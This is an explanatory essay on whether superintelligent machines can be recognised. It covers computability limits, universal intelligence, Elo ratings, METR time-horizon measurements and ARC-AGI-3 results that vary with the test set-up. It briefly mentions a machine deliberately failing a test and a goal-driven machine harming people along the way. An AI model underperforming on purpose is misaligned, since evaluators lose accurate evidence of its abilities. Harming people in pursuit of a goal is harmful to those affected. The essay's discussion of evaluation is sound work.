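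If questions have a maximum length and answers have a fixed time limit, superintelligence is decidable in principle, as harm is under such limits. An algorithm could put every question to the machine and look up its answers in a finite list of every set of answers that is good enough, though nobody could do this in practice. Without the time limit, the algorithm might wait forever for an answer to the first question, and Rice's theorem would apply again.

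### A score that no algorithm can compute

Not every definition of intelligence includes speed. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure called *universal intelligence*. They consider an agent that interacts with an environment by taking actions and receiving observations and rewards. The measure combines its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

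Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore matter most, but every environment affects the score. An agent that is excellent at chess but very bad at everything else can't get a high score.

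No algorithm can compute this score for every agent, or even the weights in it. Suppose an algorithm could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print. So there is no such algorithm.

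In this definition, the environment waits for the agent's next action, so a machine that took a year over each action would get the same score as a fast machine that chose the same actions. The score depends only on the function that the agent computes. "Scores above a certain level" is therefore a semantic property, and Rice's theorem applies to it if some programs reach that level and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that no algorithm can recognise every superior machine under this definition, but they would need a different proof for a definition that includes speed.

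An uncomputable score can still have useful bounds. If an agent has earned a reward of 0.9 in an environment for which we have a 10-bit program, its score is at least 0.9/1,024. Tests in more environments raise this lower bound but can't establish the exact score, because the untested environments still carry some weight. The weights also depend on which programming language we use to measure a program's length, so choosing another language might reverse the ranking of two agents.

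### Judging a machine by what it does

The claim that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived needs more support than the undecidability of a question about code, because people can also learn about a machine by watching it perform. Alfonseca and colleagues write that machines can beat the best human players at chess, checkers, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and some kinds of poker. People learned this by letting the machines play, not from an algorithm that can recognise every good chess program.

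In a narrow field, we can sometimes know before the first game that a machine will not lose. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that they had solved checkers. They proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and they had a program that could always get at least a draw. We know from the proof, rather than from the program's results, that nobody can beat it.

Nobody has a comparable proof for a machine that is supposed to be superior in general, so developers have to rely on tests before they release it. How much the tests can establish depends on the definition of superiority. Fox uses one from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described in the 1960s a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". If people still do better in a single field, the machine doesn't meet this standard. But if the list of fields is open-ended,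 no finite set of tests can show that the machine meets it, since it might fail in the next field. The program K, for example, passes every test whose questions are too short to trigger its failure.

Bostrom's requirement of superiority in "practically every field" is less strict, because a machine can fail to surpass humans in one field and still qualify. The definition doesn't specify how many such failures would disqualify it, so no examiner could settle borderline cases, regardless of whether the arguments from computability are correct.

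A machine can also fail a test it could pass, for example because it lacks a suitable tool or fails on purpose. Success shows that the machine can do the task under the test's conditions, but failure is good evidence of inability only if the testers gave the machine a fair chance and it was trying.

Evidence of a machine's abilities keeps growing after its release. If it outperformed the best people in every field tested, year after year, hardly anyone would doubt its superiority, even without a proof. But people would learn this only after letting it act in the world. Anyone who wanted to know beforehand in order to take precautions would have to rely on the proofs and tests available at the time.

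### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that people can't foresee what a mind much greater than theirs would do. In 2008 Yudkowsky took up this idea and pointed out that we can still often foresee the outcome. If you could predict every move a chess champion would make, you could play just as well yourself. But you can expect the champion to beat a beginner without knowing any of the moves.

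Chess ratings turn this expectation into a number. In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them over many games, with a draw counting as half a win. With an 800-point gap, the expected score is about 99%. The ratings are calculated entirely from past results, so the method works equally well for people and for programs that nobody understands.

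A person can therefore know that a machine is superior at something without being able to predict its actions. But someone who is sure that a machine will achieve its goal may not know whether it will hurt anyone in the process, so even a reliable test for superiority wouldn't solve the harming problem.

The expectation also relies on the new task being similar to the old ones. A machine's chess rating is good evidence of how well it will play its next game, but poor evidence of its ability in medicine. To recognise a superintelligence, evaluators need something like a rating for general ability, and by 2026 they were having trouble producing one.

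### Running out of hard tasks

METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by timing people, and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that gives the AI's probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this probability is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the AI can handle, not how long the AI works.

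The tasks mainly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and results are uneven even within these fields. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its ability ends. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes the same problem with different tasks, which models had to complete without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came so close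 to the maximum score that its time horizon could only be estimated as between 8 minutes and an hour.

The unit of measurement is also a problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For the AIs, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

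*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows that estimates of AIs' time horizons depend partly on how human performance is measured. METR averages the times of people who complete a task, and taking account of those who tried and failed raises the estimates by 28% to 47%. The rate of progress is more certain, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

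In November 2026 METR published new measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of them, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

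In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such measurements exaggerate what AI can do at work, because evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He reports that from June to October, the length of research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results had implied. If he is right, a machine might exceed METR's scale long before it surpassed people at the work the scale is supposed to represent.

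### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring penalises trial and error. If a capable human player needs 10 actions to complete a level and a machine needs 100, the machine scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% overall.

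In September GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter for features that OpenAI had designed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The adapter made more difference than how hard the model reasoned, since Astra still scored 96.7% through it with the reasoning setting at "none".

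OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes the gain from the same two features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the standard set-up. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web corrects this comparison and admits having made it too.

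ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard set-up, which treats every company's model alike, is better for comparing models, while the adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Testers who had used only the standard set-up could easily have concluded that people were still ahead.

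High scores can also mislead. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game, with the help of software that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's result is more impressive because its adapter wasn't made for particular games, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-like general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most other problems lack.

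By 20 November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same list gives the original GPT-6 99.95%, so these figures aren't comparable with Astra's 62.7%. The test, which had been too hard for every model eight months earlier, was now too easy to separate the best ones.

None of these difficulties comes from undecidability. A shortage of tasks would have the same effect if superintelligence were decidable. METR needed harder tasks and made some. ARC Prize can publish results from more than one set-up, and it is already considering what its next test should measure.

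Some practical limits will be harder to remove. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to complete it, which is impossible for a task that no person can complete. ErnestScribbler notes that METR already relies on rough estimates for tasks at which nobody succeeded. A scale based on human performance therefore becomes unreliable when a machine starts to surpass the best people. We can still compare machines with people on tasks whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a proof, because a machine that proves what no mathematician could has clearly done better. Judgement is harder to compare. METR's staff could see that the models' test designs were useless to them, but if a design were better than anything they could produce, they might not recognise this until they had used it for some time.

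It is still fairly easy to tell that the models METR tested in November are not superintelligent in Good's sense. A superintelligence would have to outdo people at assessing philosophical arguments, and these models did worse than people. That result is also provisional, since a better set-up might raise their scores, as one did for Astra.
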